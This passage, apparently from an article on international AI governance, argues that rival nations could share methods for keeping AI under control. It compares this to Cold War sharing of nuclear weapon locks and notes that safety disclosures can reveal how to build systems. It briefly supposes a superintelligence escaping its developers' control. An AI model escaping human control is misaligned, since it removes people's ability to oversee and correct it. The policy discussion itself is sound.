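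Countries may find it easier to agree on AI safety than on the speed of AI development. No country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so Rendall and colleagues want governments to share what they learn about keeping AI under control, even without a treaty. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. But Hatz describes a study by Jeffrey Ding which found that sharing more complex nuclear safety technology required close cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. A laboratory can publish a general method for testing AI systems, but explaining to a rival how to make a particular system safe may also reveal how to build it.
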